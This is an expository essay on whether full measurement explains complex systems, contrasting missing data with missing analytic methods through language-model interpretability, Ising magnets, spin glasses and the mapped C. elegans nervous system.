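# Can Complete Measurement Explain Evolved and Learned Systems?

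## Missing measurements and missing methods

People can fail to understand a large system because they have not measured enough of it, or because they have the measurements but do not know how to work out the combined effect of a huge number of interactions. Biologists have usually faced both problems at once, so they have had little reason to ask which one was limiting their understanding.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show that missing measurements and missing methods are separate problems. Such a model is a file of numbers plus a short program for multiplying and adding them. Its builders can read every number in the file and log every intermediate result while the model works on a question, but they still cannot say, in general, why it does what it does. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, opens its research pages, the *Transformer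 Circuits Thread*, by stating that nobody really knows how these models work internally. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, report that every leading AI laboratory now has a team trying to find out what its own models are doing. These teams have made some progress, and Anthropic describes techniques for putting a model's inner workings into plain language. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a full account of those workings as the long-term aim of Anthropic's team, but reports that over the past year its priorities have moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

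A bottle of gas is the reverse case. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and nobody has tracked them. Physicists can nonetheless predict its pressure from its temperature and volume, and explain why the prediction works. Tracking the molecules would not obviously help. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" and no way to recognise the water's turbulence or temperature in it.

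### What the numbers in a neural network are

Language models are neural networks, which are built from artificial neurons. An artificial neuron has little in common with a living cell and is just a small formula. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a fixed factor, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, for instance: "if the sum is negative, output zero; otherwise output the sum". With inputs 2 and 3 and factors 1.5 and −0.5, a neuron with this rule outputs 1.5. The factors are the network's weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers arrange the neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The last layer gives the answer, such as a label for a picture or, in a language model, a probability for each possible next piece of text. A learning algorithm sets the weights. *How Complexity Contributes to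 Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the usual procedure: the algorithm starts from some initial weights, measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The weights stay fixed after training, but the numbers that the neurons output, called activations, differ from input to input.

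### Two causes of opacity

A system can be opaque because measurements are missing, meaning that nobody has recorded some of the facts about its parts or connections. It can also be opaque because methods are missing, meaning that the facts are recorded but no known analysis turns them into an explanation of the whole. We can tell these cases apart by asking whether one more measurement, analyzed with today's methods, would improve the explanation. If it would, measurements are missing, and if it would not and the explanation is still poor, methods are missing. Another measurement would not improve the explanation of the gas either, but that explanation is already good, so the gas is not opaque.

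"One more measurement" should mean another batch or kind of fact, since a single extra reading rarely changes anyone's mind. A calculation from recorded facts does not count as a measurement. A researcher who feeds a new sentence to a language model and logs the activations learns something, but has only calculated what the weights and the sentence already determined. Putting a new electrode into a rat's brain does count, because the existing records did not imply what it would pick up. Researchers can lack both measurements and methods for a system, and what is missing can change over time, because someone may invent an analysis that needs data nobody thought to collect.

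Whether measurements or methods are missing also depends on who has access to the system. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post about a university event, objects to a lecture slide that called AIs "black boxes" because no one fully understands them. Henry argues that the slide combines two claims, that people cannot look inside and that they do not yet fully understand what they see. A customer who can only exchange text with a company's model lacks measurements because they cannot look inside, while anyone who has the weights can look inside and lacks only methods.

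Philosophers of science have debated much the same distinction under the name of opacity, at first in relation to computer simulations. For Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether to trust the result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature rules out ever knowing them. This definition treats opacity as a lack of access, though the obstacle is the speed and number of the steps, not secrecy. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition leaves open which steps are relevant. If they are large chunks of the calculation, a scientist may well know the outcome of each, and then the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart instead calls a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult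 to know and understand why its outcomes arise, which covers more than access. A 2016 account by Jenna Burrell, quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, moves further from access by attributing the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between optimisation over a great many dimensions and the scale at which humans reason.

Creel's own account fits trained networks best. It leaves out secrecy and the layperson's lack of training, and keeps only the opacity that troubles skilled people with the system in front of them. They may know which algorithm a program carries out, or how the code carries it out, or what happened in one run on particular hardware and data, and knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing another. With the weights and a new picture in hand, as Creel points out, a person could trace the response of every neuron in a smaller network and predict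 how it will classify the picture. That person would still not know what procedure the network had learned, or how much each neuron contributed to the result. This is a case of missing methods in all but name. (Stein and Raidl make a parallel argument about training, where full access to the learning process does not make it understood either.)

### Four things called understanding

Whether an explanation is "poor" depends on what people want from it, and the word "understanding" covers at least four achievements. Prediction means saying what a system will do before it does it. Simulation means running a copy of the system step by step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* explains that scientists often do this when they cannot solve a model's equations directly. Control means getting the system to do what one wants. A compact explanation is a description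 that accounts for the behaviour and is much shorter than the full list of parts and values. It is possible to achieve one of these without another, as when a life insurer predicts the number of deaths next year without simulating any of them.

It is possible to predict, simulate and control a system without being able to explain it briefly. A small example is a box with a lamp and ten on-off switches, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. For each setting, the builder tossed a coin and wired the box so that the lamp lights if the coin came up heads. Someone who tries every setting and writes down the results can predict the lamp without error, simulate the box by building a second one, and control it by looking up a setting that gives the result they want. But they cannot explain in a few words why one setting lights the lamp and another doesn't.

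Cleverness would not help, because fewer than one in 1,024 such tables has a description more than ten digits shorter than the table itself. Each table is a string of 1,024 ones and zeros, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. If descriptions are also written in ones and zeros, fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ of them are that short, and each picks out at most one table. "The builder tossed coins" is a short and true account of where the table came from, but nobody could work out from it which settings light the lamp.

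Suppose a second box lights its lamp whenever an odd number of switches is on. Its table is just as long as the first box's, and the results may look nearly as patternless, but this one-sentence rule replaces the whole table. A person with both tables has measured both boxes exhaustively and may be equally baffled by them, although the second box has a short explanation and the first almost certainly has none. "Missing methods" therefore covers both systems whose short explanation nobody has found and systems that have no short explanation. It is hard to tell from outside which kind a real system is. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest description of an arbitrary string.

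Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, put trained networks somewhere on this scale by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge a position, despite many instructional books, and Lillicrap and Kording expect a network that plays Go well to reflect the game's complexity. They also hold that a compact explanation of a network should let a programmer write the network directly, without training. A description could be short and still fail this standard. Engineers had compressed networks that classify photographs to roughly 100,000 adjustable numbers, and Lillicrap and Kording judged the results no more readable to humans than before. They argue that networks of human-level ability will resist compact description because the world such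 networks have to deal with is messy. This is a plausibility argument, and they allow that somebody may yet find a suitable language for describing trained networks.

### Counting interactions

A complete list of parts is far from an explanation, and much of the reason is arithmetic. The interaction order of an effect is the number of parts one must consider together to account for it. The order is one if each part simply adds its own contribution, two if a part's effect depends on the state of one other part, and so on.

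The small worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which form 45,451 pairs, 4,545,100 triples and about 340 million groups of four. The number of subsets of every size is 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A laboratory that tested one group per minute, day and night, would need about a month for the pairs, just under nine years for the triples and more than six centuries for the groups of four. So even if a team can record every part of a system this size, and perhaps every pairwise connection, it cannot test what the parts do in every combination.

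These figures are upper limits, and a system may be far below them. The table of any ten-switch box can be written exactly as a sum of 1,024 terms, one for each possible group of switches: a constant for the empty group, 10 single-switch terms, 45 pair terms and so on. The coin-toss box typically needs nearly all of them. The odd-number box, if "off" is written as +1 and "on" as −1, needs only the term for all ten switches together. Someone who studied that box but ignored the tenth switch would find the lamp lit exactly half the time at every setting of the other nine, and might conclude that the switches have no effect. High interaction order can therefore hide a simple rule from anyone who tests parts singly or in pairs, but it does not by itself make the rule long.

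Explaining a system therefore depends on how many of the possible interactions matter, and on whether anyone can find those without checking all the rest. A system is tractable if we can analyze it with much less work than running or listing all of it would take.

### Weaver's three classes

In *Science and Complexity*, the mathematician Warren Weaver (1948), then at the Rockefeller Foundation, sorted scientific problems along these lines. He called the first class problems of simplicity. They involve two variables, or at most three or four, and physical science before 1900 was largely about them. One example is the path of a single ball on a billiard table. Two or three balls are much harder to analyse, and ten or fifteen are unmanageable. According to Weaver, the theory of each collision is good, but following so many balls in detail takes too much labour.

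With millions of balls on a very large table, the problem gets easier again. Nobody can follow a given ball, but statistical methods can precisely answer questions such as how many balls per second hit a stretch of rail, or how far a ball travels on average between collisions. Weaver calls this disorganized complexity. The methods work better as the number of variables grows, and they don't require a theory of the single event, which is why an insurer can stay solvent without knowing when any one customer will die. They do require disorder. If someone lines the balls up parallel to one rail and sends them all off exactly at right angles to the row, they never collide with each other, and the statistical answers are wrong.

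Organized complexity lies between simplicity and disorganized complexity, and its problems involve a sizable number of factors that are interrelated in a non-random way. Weaver's examples include how a gene expresses itself in the adult organism, what aging is in biochemical terms, and what the price of wheat depends on. Even when such problems involve a great many variables, averages fail on them because the arrangement of the parts matters. According to Weaver, science in 1948 had powerful methods for the other two classes but had made only minor progress on organized complexity. He hoped that electronic computers and multidisciplinary teams would bring much more within fifty years.

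Weaver's biological examples could not show whether missing measurements or missing methods made the systems opaque, because biologists then lacked both. Weaver himself says that the important quantities in the life sciences had often not been measured or even identified. His classification also doesn't specify how organized a system must be before averages fail to describe it. Lillicrap and Kording offer a partial criterion when they ask why a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to describe a gas. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep almost no trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that in effect reaches back to the animal's birth.

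## Gases and magnets: large systems that theory can handle

The pressure of a litre of air is steady because it is the total of a huge number of small molecular impacts on the wall, whose random variations largely cancel out. Suppose that N parts contribute independently, each adding an amount with average a and standard deviation s (the typical distance from the average). The total then has average Na. For independent quantities the squares of the standard deviations add up, so the total has standard deviation s√N. Its relative fluctuation, the standard deviation divided by the average, is (s/a)/√N, which shrinks as the system grows.

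When particles come and go independently, the relative fluctuation in their number is 1/√N, where N is the average count. With 10²² molecules, that is one part in 10¹¹, far too small for a pressure gauge to detect. With ten copies of a protein in a cell, it is about 32 per cent, and often more because many cells make proteins in bursts. A biologist may therefore have to count the molecules to predict what that cell will do next.

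The cancellation depends on the contributions being independent. If every pair has correlation ρ, the relative fluctuation of a large total levels off at (s/a)√ρ instead of shrinking to zero. With ρ = 0.01 and s = a, it stays at 10 per cent or more however many parts there are. Molecules in air are independent enough that this does not matter. The atoms of a magnet influence one another strongly, so a theory of magnets needs more than averaging.

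### The Ising model

An iron magnet loses its magnetism when heated above about 770 °C. This is a phase transition, a sharp change in a material's state at a particular temperature, like boiling. *Upper and lower bounds for the critical point* (Qiu, 2026) describes the Ising model as the simplest model of such a transition. The model treats each atom as a "spin" with a value of +1 or −1 and places the spins on a regular grid. Each pair of neighbouring spins adds −J to the energy if they agree and +J if they differ, where J is positive. At temperature T, an arrangement of spins with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is a constant of nature that converts temperature into energy.

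Neighbouring spins are therefore more likely to agree than to differ, but much more likely only at low temperature. For an isolated pair, each arrangement in which the spins agree is e^(2J/kT) times as probable as each one in which they differ. That factor is about 7.4 when kT = J and about 1.2 when kT = 10J.

The shape of the grid and the single number J/kT specify this model completely, so nothing about it is left to measure. But it has too many configurations to list. A cube with ten spins along each side has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰¹. Physicists mostly want to know the magnetisation m, the average value of a spin. It is zero when the two values are equally common and +1 or −1 when all the spins agree.

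### Mean-field theory

Consider one spin with z neighbours. Its share of the energy is −J times its own value times the sum of its neighbours' values. That sum varies from moment to moment, and mean-field theory replaces it with its average, zm. The spin then has just two possible energies, −zJm if its value is +1 and +zJm if it is −1, with probabilities proportional to e^(zJm/kT) and e^(−zJm/kT). Its average value is the difference between these two numbers divided by their sum, a ratio that mathematicians call the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh. Since this spin is no different from any other, its average value must also be m, which gives the mean-field equation:

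m = tanh(zJm/kT)

In a cubic grid each spin has six neighbours, so at a high temperature, kT = 9J, the equation becomes m = tanh(0.667m). If we guess m = 1, the right-hand side is 0.58. Putting that back in gives 0.37, then 0.24, and the values keep falling towards zero. Zero is the only solution because tanh x is smaller than x for every positive x, so the model is not magnetic at this temperature.

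At kT = 3J the equation is m = tanh(2m). An initial guess of 0.1 now grows to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles at about 0.958, which means that about 98 of every 100 spins have the same value. The solution −0.958 is equally good. Zero also solves the equation, but any slight excess of one value grows. Nonzero solutions exist only when kT is below zJ, which is 6J for the cubic grid.

So a problem with 2ᴺ configurations has become one equation with one unknown, because the spins are interchangeable and the same equation holds for each.

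The approximation ignores the correlation between neighbours. The neighbours of a +1 spin are more likely than average to be +1, so the spins form patches, and a spin inside a patch has surroundings unlike the overall average. Mean-field theory in effect applies the averaging argument to a spin's neighbours, and six is a small number to average over, so the errors are large. Qiu cites simulations of up to 1,024³ spins that put the transition at J/kT = 0.221654626, or kT ≈ 4.51J, so the mean-field value of 6J is a third too high. For a chain of spins, each with two neighbours, mean-field theory predicts a transition at kT = 2J, but there is none at any temperature above zero.

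Mean-field theory also gets the approach to the transition wrong. It predicts that just below the critical temperature T_c, magnetisation is proportional to (T_c − T) raised to the power 0.5. The actual power, called a critical exponent, is about 0.326 in three dimensions and exactly 0.125 in two. *Scale invariance, fractal dynamics, and critical exponents at the phase transition* (2026) notes that mean-field theory explains qualitatively why a critical point exists, but is imprecise about what happens there and does badly in low dimensions. Its exponents are correct in four or more dimensions.

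### Renormalization

Near the transition, spins agree in patches of many sizes, from a few atoms up to a maximum called the correlation length. This maximum grows without limit as the temperature approaches T_c. No single average can represent patches of all these sizes. Renormalization handles them one size at a time by repeatedly coarse-graining the system. Leo Kadanoff proposed the idea for magnets in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson developed it into a method of calculation in the early 1970s.

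A round of renormalization on a flat grid might start by dividing the grid into blocks of three by three spins. Each block becomes a single new spin, which takes the majority value of the nine old ones. Physicists then work out what couplings between the new spins would give their configurations the same probabilities that the original magnet implies, and rescale the grid so that the new spins are as far apart as the old ones were. The result is another magnet on the same kind of grid, with a ninth as many spins and different couplings, and they repeat the procedure on it.

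On a chain of spins we can carry this out exactly, and it is simplest to remove every second spin instead of taking majorities. Write K for J/kT. A removed spin had a neighbour on each side, with values a and b. Adding up the probabilities for its two possible values gives e^(K(a+b)) + e^(−K(a+b)), which is e^(2K) + e^(−2K) if a and b agree and 2 if they differ. The two remaining spins therefore behave as if they were direct neighbours with a new coupling K′, where

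e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K))/2

If the chain starts at K = 1, successive rounds reduce it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. After four rounds the remaining spins, which were sixteen places apart in the original chain, are almost independent. The same happens however strong the starting coupling is, although a stronger one may take more rounds. This is why a chain has no magnetic phase, although mean-field theory wrongly predicts one.

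The calculation is messier in two and three dimensions. Removing spins produces new couplings, between second neighbours and among groups of four spins, and the list grows with each round, so physicists have to cut it short or approximate. Overall, the couplings still shrink towards zero from round to round above the critical temperature, as on the chain. Below it they grow, and the coarse-grained magnet ends up fully aligned. Exactly at the critical temperature they settle at a fixed point, where another round changes nothing.

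The fixed point explains why microscopic detail stops mattering. Near it, each round multiplies each kind of small deviation by its own factor. For Ising magnets, only a difference from the critical temperature and an outside magnetic field have factors greater than one. Other deviations, such as those caused by couplings between second neighbours or by a different grid, shrink. If a round halves one of them, ten rounds reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. In a magnet very close to its critical temperature, the temperature difference takes many rounds to become large, and by then the details have become negligible. Further from the critical temperature, it takes fewer rounds, so more of the detail survives.

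The critical exponents depend only on these factors, so materials whose couplings lead to the same fixed point have the same exponents. Qiu notes that the class of the three-dimensional Ising model includes magnets with one preferred axis and the critical point at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable. A fluid has no spins and no grid, so a striking amount of detail can be ignored when calculating the exponents. That detail still matters for other questions. The critical temperature, for example, depends on the microscopic couplings and has to be calculated or measured for each material.

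### The missing exact solution in three dimensions

The two-dimensional Ising model has an exact mathematical solution. Lars Onsager derived its free energy in 1944, and C. N. Yang published a formula for its magnetisation in 1952. The free energy is a function of temperature from which the energy, entropy and transition temperature can be calculated. On the square grid, the transition occurs at kT = 2J/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269J.

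Nobody had found a comparable solution in three dimensions by 23 November 2026, the date of Qiu's *Percolation in the three-dimensional Ising model*. The paper gives the usual explanation that the three-dimensional model lacks the special algebraic structures that make the two-dimensional one solvable. Even locating the transition rigorously takes a lot of work. Qiu proves that it lies between kT = 4.36J and 4.62J, using a computer-assisted argument that includes an automaton of almost 13 million states for counting paths through the grid. Qiu believes these are the sharpest rigorous bounds so far.

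An exact formula for the three-dimensional Ising model would be a great achievement in mathematics, but physicists can already predict and explain most of what they want to know without one, so it would be odd to call the model opaque. Simulations have located its transition to about eight significant figures. According to *100 Glorious Years of the Ising Model* (2026), physicists also know its critical exponents accurately from renormalization and simulation, and most precisely from the conformal bootstrap, a technique that works out which exponents are consistent with the symmetries of a critical point. Renormalization also explains why fluids have the same exponents.

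### Spin glasses

Every coupling in the Ising model has the same strength, whereas the couplings in a spin glass all differ. The original examples were metals such as copper containing a few per cent of manganese, where the coupling between two manganese atoms may favour agreement or disagreement depending on the distance between them. Such couplings can conflict, which physicists call frustration. If A and B should agree, and B and C should agree, but A and C should differ, no assignment of values satisfies all three couplings. A large frustrated system can have a great many configurations that differ widely but have nearly the same low energy.

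In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a version simple enough for theory. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, every spin interacts with every other spin, and each coupling's strength is drawn at random from a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1/N, where N is the number of spins. A sample with 1,000 spins has 499,500 couplings, all different. *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington--Kirkpatrick model* (2026) notes that the model keeps disorder and frustration but is easier to analyse than a real lattice, where even basic questions about low temperatures remain difficult.

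Sherrington and Kirkpatrick derived a formula for the free energy, but at low temperatures it gave a negative entropy, which is impossible for a system of two-valued parts. They had assumed, in effect, that any two configurations picked at random from the same sample, with the probabilities that apply at its temperature, resemble each other to the same degree. The overlap measures this resemblance. It is the product of a spin's values in the two configurations, averaged over all spins. Identical configurations have overlap 1, and unrelated ones have overlap near 0.

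Giorgio Parisi's solution, published in 1979 and 1980, replaced that one number with a distribution of overlaps. In his account, the likely configurations of a cold sample form clusters, which contain smaller clusters and so on, like the branches of a family tree. The overlap of two configurations depends on how far back their branches separate. This gave a new formula for the free energy, which implies, for example, that the lowest possible energy of a large sample is about −0.763 per spin. Parisi derived it with the replica method, in which one calculates with n copies of the system and then lets n go to zero. Nobody could justify that last step mathematically at the time. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick Model up to Criticality*, credit Michel Talagrand with the proof of the formula, published in 2006, and Dmitry Panchenko with the later proof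 of the tree-like arrangement.

This theory covers typical properties. In a large sample, the free energy per spin is almost the same for nearly every draw of the couplings, so a physicist can predict it from the bell curve alone, without measuring any of the 499,500 couplings. But because the formula uses only the bell curve, it can't be used to determine which spins are +1 in a particular sample. To find that out, a physicist has to compute it from that sample's couplings.

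Above the transition temperature there is now a proof that this is feasible. Du and colleagues study simulated annealing, which starts with random spins at a very high temperature, repeatedly picks one spin and redraws its value given the others, and slowly lowers the temperature. They prove that at every temperature above the transition it quickly produces configurations with very nearly the right probabilities, for all but a vanishing fraction of coupling tables. (They also describe a concurrent result from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which proves that the redrawing works fast at these temperatures even without the gradual cooling.)

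The result holds for "all but a vanishing fraction" of coupling tables, so it may not hold for a particular sample. The proof by Du and colleagues relies heavily on the randomness of the couplings and, as they say, gives no efficient way to check whether the result holds for a given table. Many earlier proofs did provide a check, because they relied on properties of the table that a computer can calculate directly, but they worked only at temperatures more than about twice the transition temperature.

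### The lowest-energy state of one sample

In 1982 Francisco Barahona showed that the difficulty of finding a spin glass's ground state, the configuration with the lowest energy, depends on the lattice, even when every coupling is known. If the lattice is planar, meaning that it can be drawn flat with no couplings crossing, a fast algorithm exists, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of spins. In three dimensions the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also give fast solutions to every problem whose proposed answers are quick to check, including thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

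The planar algorithm turns the search for a ground state into a pairing problem. On a square grid, each small square has four spins joined by four couplings. If an odd number of those couplings favour disagreement, no assignment of values can satisfy all four, and the square is frustrated. In any configuration, short lines drawn across the unsatisfied couplings join into paths that connect frustrated squares in pairs, apart from closed loops, which only add energy, and paths that run off the edge of the grid. Each coupling that a path crosses raises the energy by twice the coupling's strength, so finding the ground state means pairing up the frustrated squares by the paths that add the least total energy. Computer scientists call this a minimum-weight perfect matching and have had fast algorithms for it since the 1960s. *The stiffness exponent of two-dimensional Ising spin glasses for non-periodic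 boundary conditions* mentions an implementation that handled grids of up to 1,800 by 1,800 spins, more than three million in all.

In three dimensions the unsatisfied couplings form surfaces instead of paths, and there are no longer pairs of points to match. According to *Genetic embedded matching approach to ground states in continuous-spin systems* (2007), the problem also becomes NP-hard on a flat lattice if the spins are in an external magnetic field. *Optimizing glassy p-spin models* (2010) proves that it is NP-hard on a flat lattice when the couplings act on three spins at a time instead of two.

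An ordinary three-dimensional spin glass has only pairwise couplings (interaction order two), and about three numbers per spin describe it completely. But nobody has a general method for computing the ground state from those numbers in reasonable time. There is nothing more to measure, so the obstacle is clearly a lack of methods. A system can therefore be intractable even when its description is compact and its interaction order is low.

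NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, however, and many samples are much easier. *Genetic embedded matching* describes an extraordinarily broad spread of difficulty among samples. *Computer Science in Physics* reports that heuristic algorithms, which aren't guaranteed to find the true ground state, seem to find it for most three-dimensional samples when researchers use them carefully.

Even a nearly optimal answer can be hard to find if the network of couplings can have any shape. When all couplings have equal strength and favour disagreement, finding the ground state is the same as Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by one of OpenAI's unreleased models, includes a proof from September 2026 that it is NP-hard to guarantee a division with more than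 about 88 per cent as many links between the groups as the best one. Near-optimal answers are easier to find when the couplings come from a known random distribution. The catalogue also lists a proof that a quantum algorithm attains the optimum of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model in the limit of very large samples.

### What the successful theories need

Mean-field theory and the gas laws rely on exchangeable parts. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, write that statistical physics usually deals with large collections of similar or identical building blocks, and that most properties of the individual blocks hardly affect the behaviour of the whole. Physicists can then leave out details even when they know them. If the parts are not exchangeable, as Lillicrap and Kording argue for brain cells, a theory of one typical part is little help in understanding the rest.

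The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model shows that theory can handle unequal couplings if their statistics are known. This can be true even of couplings that come from learning. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 model of memory stores patterns in a network of two-valued neurons by adjusting the coupling between every pair. Horner and Kühn explain that the model became open to calculation because it idealised the neurons as extremely simple and the patterns as random and unrelated. The theory could therefore use the known statistics of the patterns, which determine the couplings. It would not apply directly to a network that had stored photographs of faces, because faces are not random patterns and nobody has a formula for their statistics.

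Renormalization works without such statistics, but it requires a separation of scales. Near a phase transition, the correlation length is far greater than the distance between atoms, so coarse-graining can be repeated many times and the details can average out. Researchers have found with cellular automata that coarse-graining is possible without a phase transition, but the details are not guaranteed to average out in general. In a living cell, for example, a change to a single atom of DNA can alter the whole organism.

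Brains partly meet these conditions. Horner and Kühn note that the great majority of neurons in the human brain belong to perhaps three types, and that their connections look rather disordered on the smallest scale, both of which suit a physicist's methods. But the brain also has layers, columns and specialised areas that communicate along specific pathways. In 1996, Horner and Kühn thought a theory of how such modules work together was far out of reach. They listed a lack of analytic tools, of computing power and, perhaps most of all, of good questions to ask as obstacles, but did not mention a lack of wiring diagrams.

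## The worm and the fly: mapped nervous systems

When Horner and Kühn listed the obstacles to a theory of the brain, biologists already had a nearly complete wiring diagram of one animal's nervous system. John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner had published it in 1986 for *C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Neuroscientists now call such a map of the connections between neurons a connectome. The worm ought to be an easy case, because it has few neurons and biologists can find the same ones, known by name, in every animal.

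### What the 1986 map contained

*The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how the Cambridge team worked. Thomson cut worms into very thin slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. White tried to trace the neurons through the photographs by computer, but the laboratory's machine, with 64 kilobytes of memory, was never powerful enough. Southgate traced them by hand instead, marking each neuron with its own coloured number on each print. The project took 15 years. The finished diagram had about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and about 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between two neurons. It also had about 2,000 connections to muscles.

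No set of slices covered a whole worm, so the diagram combines several animals. Biologists who later made neurons glow in living worms found only one mistake in the tracing. But *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) describes a major gap in the diagram's coverage of the ventral nerve cord, which runs along the worm's belly. It also reports that more than 75 per cent of connections recur from one animal to the next, so even a perfect map of one worm would be slightly wrong for another.

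Biologists could derive short explanations of some behaviors directly from the diagram. The shapes and connections of the motor neurons in the ventral cord suggested that one set drives forward crawling and another backward crawling. When the Cambridge team killed each set with a laser, the worms lost the expected movement. The same approach explained the response to touch. Touch-sensitive neurons in the tail connect to the forward circuit and those in the head to the backward circuit, so the worm moves away from whatever touched it.

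In the head, which controls most of the worm's behaviour, this did not work. According to Emmons, no clear circuits were apparent there, because the neurons have so many cross-connections that one can get from any neuron to nearly any other in a few steps. Almost forty years after the map, Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, counted 26 classes of interneurons, out of 46, whose functions were still largely unknown. (Interneurons are the ones that mainly connect other neurons, as opposed to sensing things or driving muscles.)

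The diagram left out a lot that a simulation would need. Electron micrographs do not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. The number and size of the synapses between two neurons are only a rough guide to the strength of the connection, and the diagram has no information about timing. Experience and the animal's internal state can also change a connection without changing the wiring.

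Neurons also send signals outside the wiring by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that in a "wireless" connectome published in 2023, the average neuron has more neuropeptide links than synaptic ones.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

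To find out how signals actually travel, Randi, Sharma and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one by one and watched the others (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They bred worms whose neurons contain a light-sensitive protein, which lets a laser switch a cell on, and a second protein that glows more brightly when the cell is active. Coloured markers showed which neuron was which. Every 30 seconds the laser activated one neuron, usually chosen at random, for a third or half of a second, while a microscope recorded the rest of the head. They did this in 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each.

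They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of the pairs in the head, counting A to B and B to A separately. They called a pair functionally connected if activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, by any route, and set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of the pairs that passed would be false positives. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed. The true number is probably higher, because many other pairs responded sometimes but had too few or too variable trials to classify either way.

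Pairs of neurons with a direct synapse were the most likely to be functionally connected, and the likelihood fell with the number of steps between them. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs counted as functionally unconnected, and functionally connected neurons were on average 2.1 steps apart.

A signal can reach a neuron along many routes at once, so counting synapses is not a fair test of the connectome. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They took each connection's strength from synapse counts and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the genes each neuron uses, and made standard assumptions about timing. Then they activated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the responses with those of the real neurons.

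They scored the match with R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they do no better than giving every pair the average response. The score was below zero, so guessing the average every time would have been more accurate than using the simulation. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones, but the simulation got most of the amounts wrong.

One possible reason was that the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths and signs. Randi and colleagues tested this by fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements, using only the connections in the wiring diagram. The match improved but was still poor.

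The other possibility was that signals were travelling outside the mapped connections. Worms without a working *unc-31* gene have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some related substances, but most of their signalling across synapses continues. The team repeated the experiment on 18 of these mutants. A smaller proportion of neuron pairs was functionally connected than in normal worms, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still not well.

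The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all weak. Activating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses were weak or absent. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, and the shortest wired routes to them depend on tiny synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. Across the whole dataset, 53 pairs of neurons were functionally connected in normal worms but not in mutants, so they may communicate entirely outside the wiring.

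These measurements have limits. The worms were immobilised and came from an unhealthy strain that crawls at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The responses varied between trials and between animals, sometimes in sign. Atanas, Kim and colleagues found in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (2023) that certain neurons change which aspects of behaviour they encode when the animal's state changes, so at least some of this variation is probably not noise. The laser activated only one neuron at a time, so the experiment could not detect effects that depend on two or more neurons being active together.

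Even so, the new data improved predictions. The team also recorded neural activity in unstimulated worms and tried to predict which neurons would be active together. Synapse counts predicted this badly, the simulation did somewhat better, and the measured responses did best. This means the worm was hard to explain in 2023 at least partly because measurements were missing.

### How much the wires can explain

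Later work from the same group suggests that the connectome can help predict activity, though the 2023 result had made it look almost useless for this. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024) fitted a different model to the same kind of recordings. In their model, each neuron's activity at one moment depends on a weighted sum of activity a moment earlier, plus random noise, and a weight can be nonzero only where the connectome has a synapse. They then activated neurons in the model and compared its responses with those of worms left out of the fitting.

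Since worms differ, even a perfect model of the typical worm could not match a new animal exactly. The fair benchmark is how well the responses of some worms predict those of others, and the model reached 92 per cent of that benchmark. It also captured responses between neurons that have no direct connection, by passing signals along chains of several neurons. Shuffling the wiring while keeping the same number of connections made the model perform much worse. Allowing connections beyond the connectome did not help.

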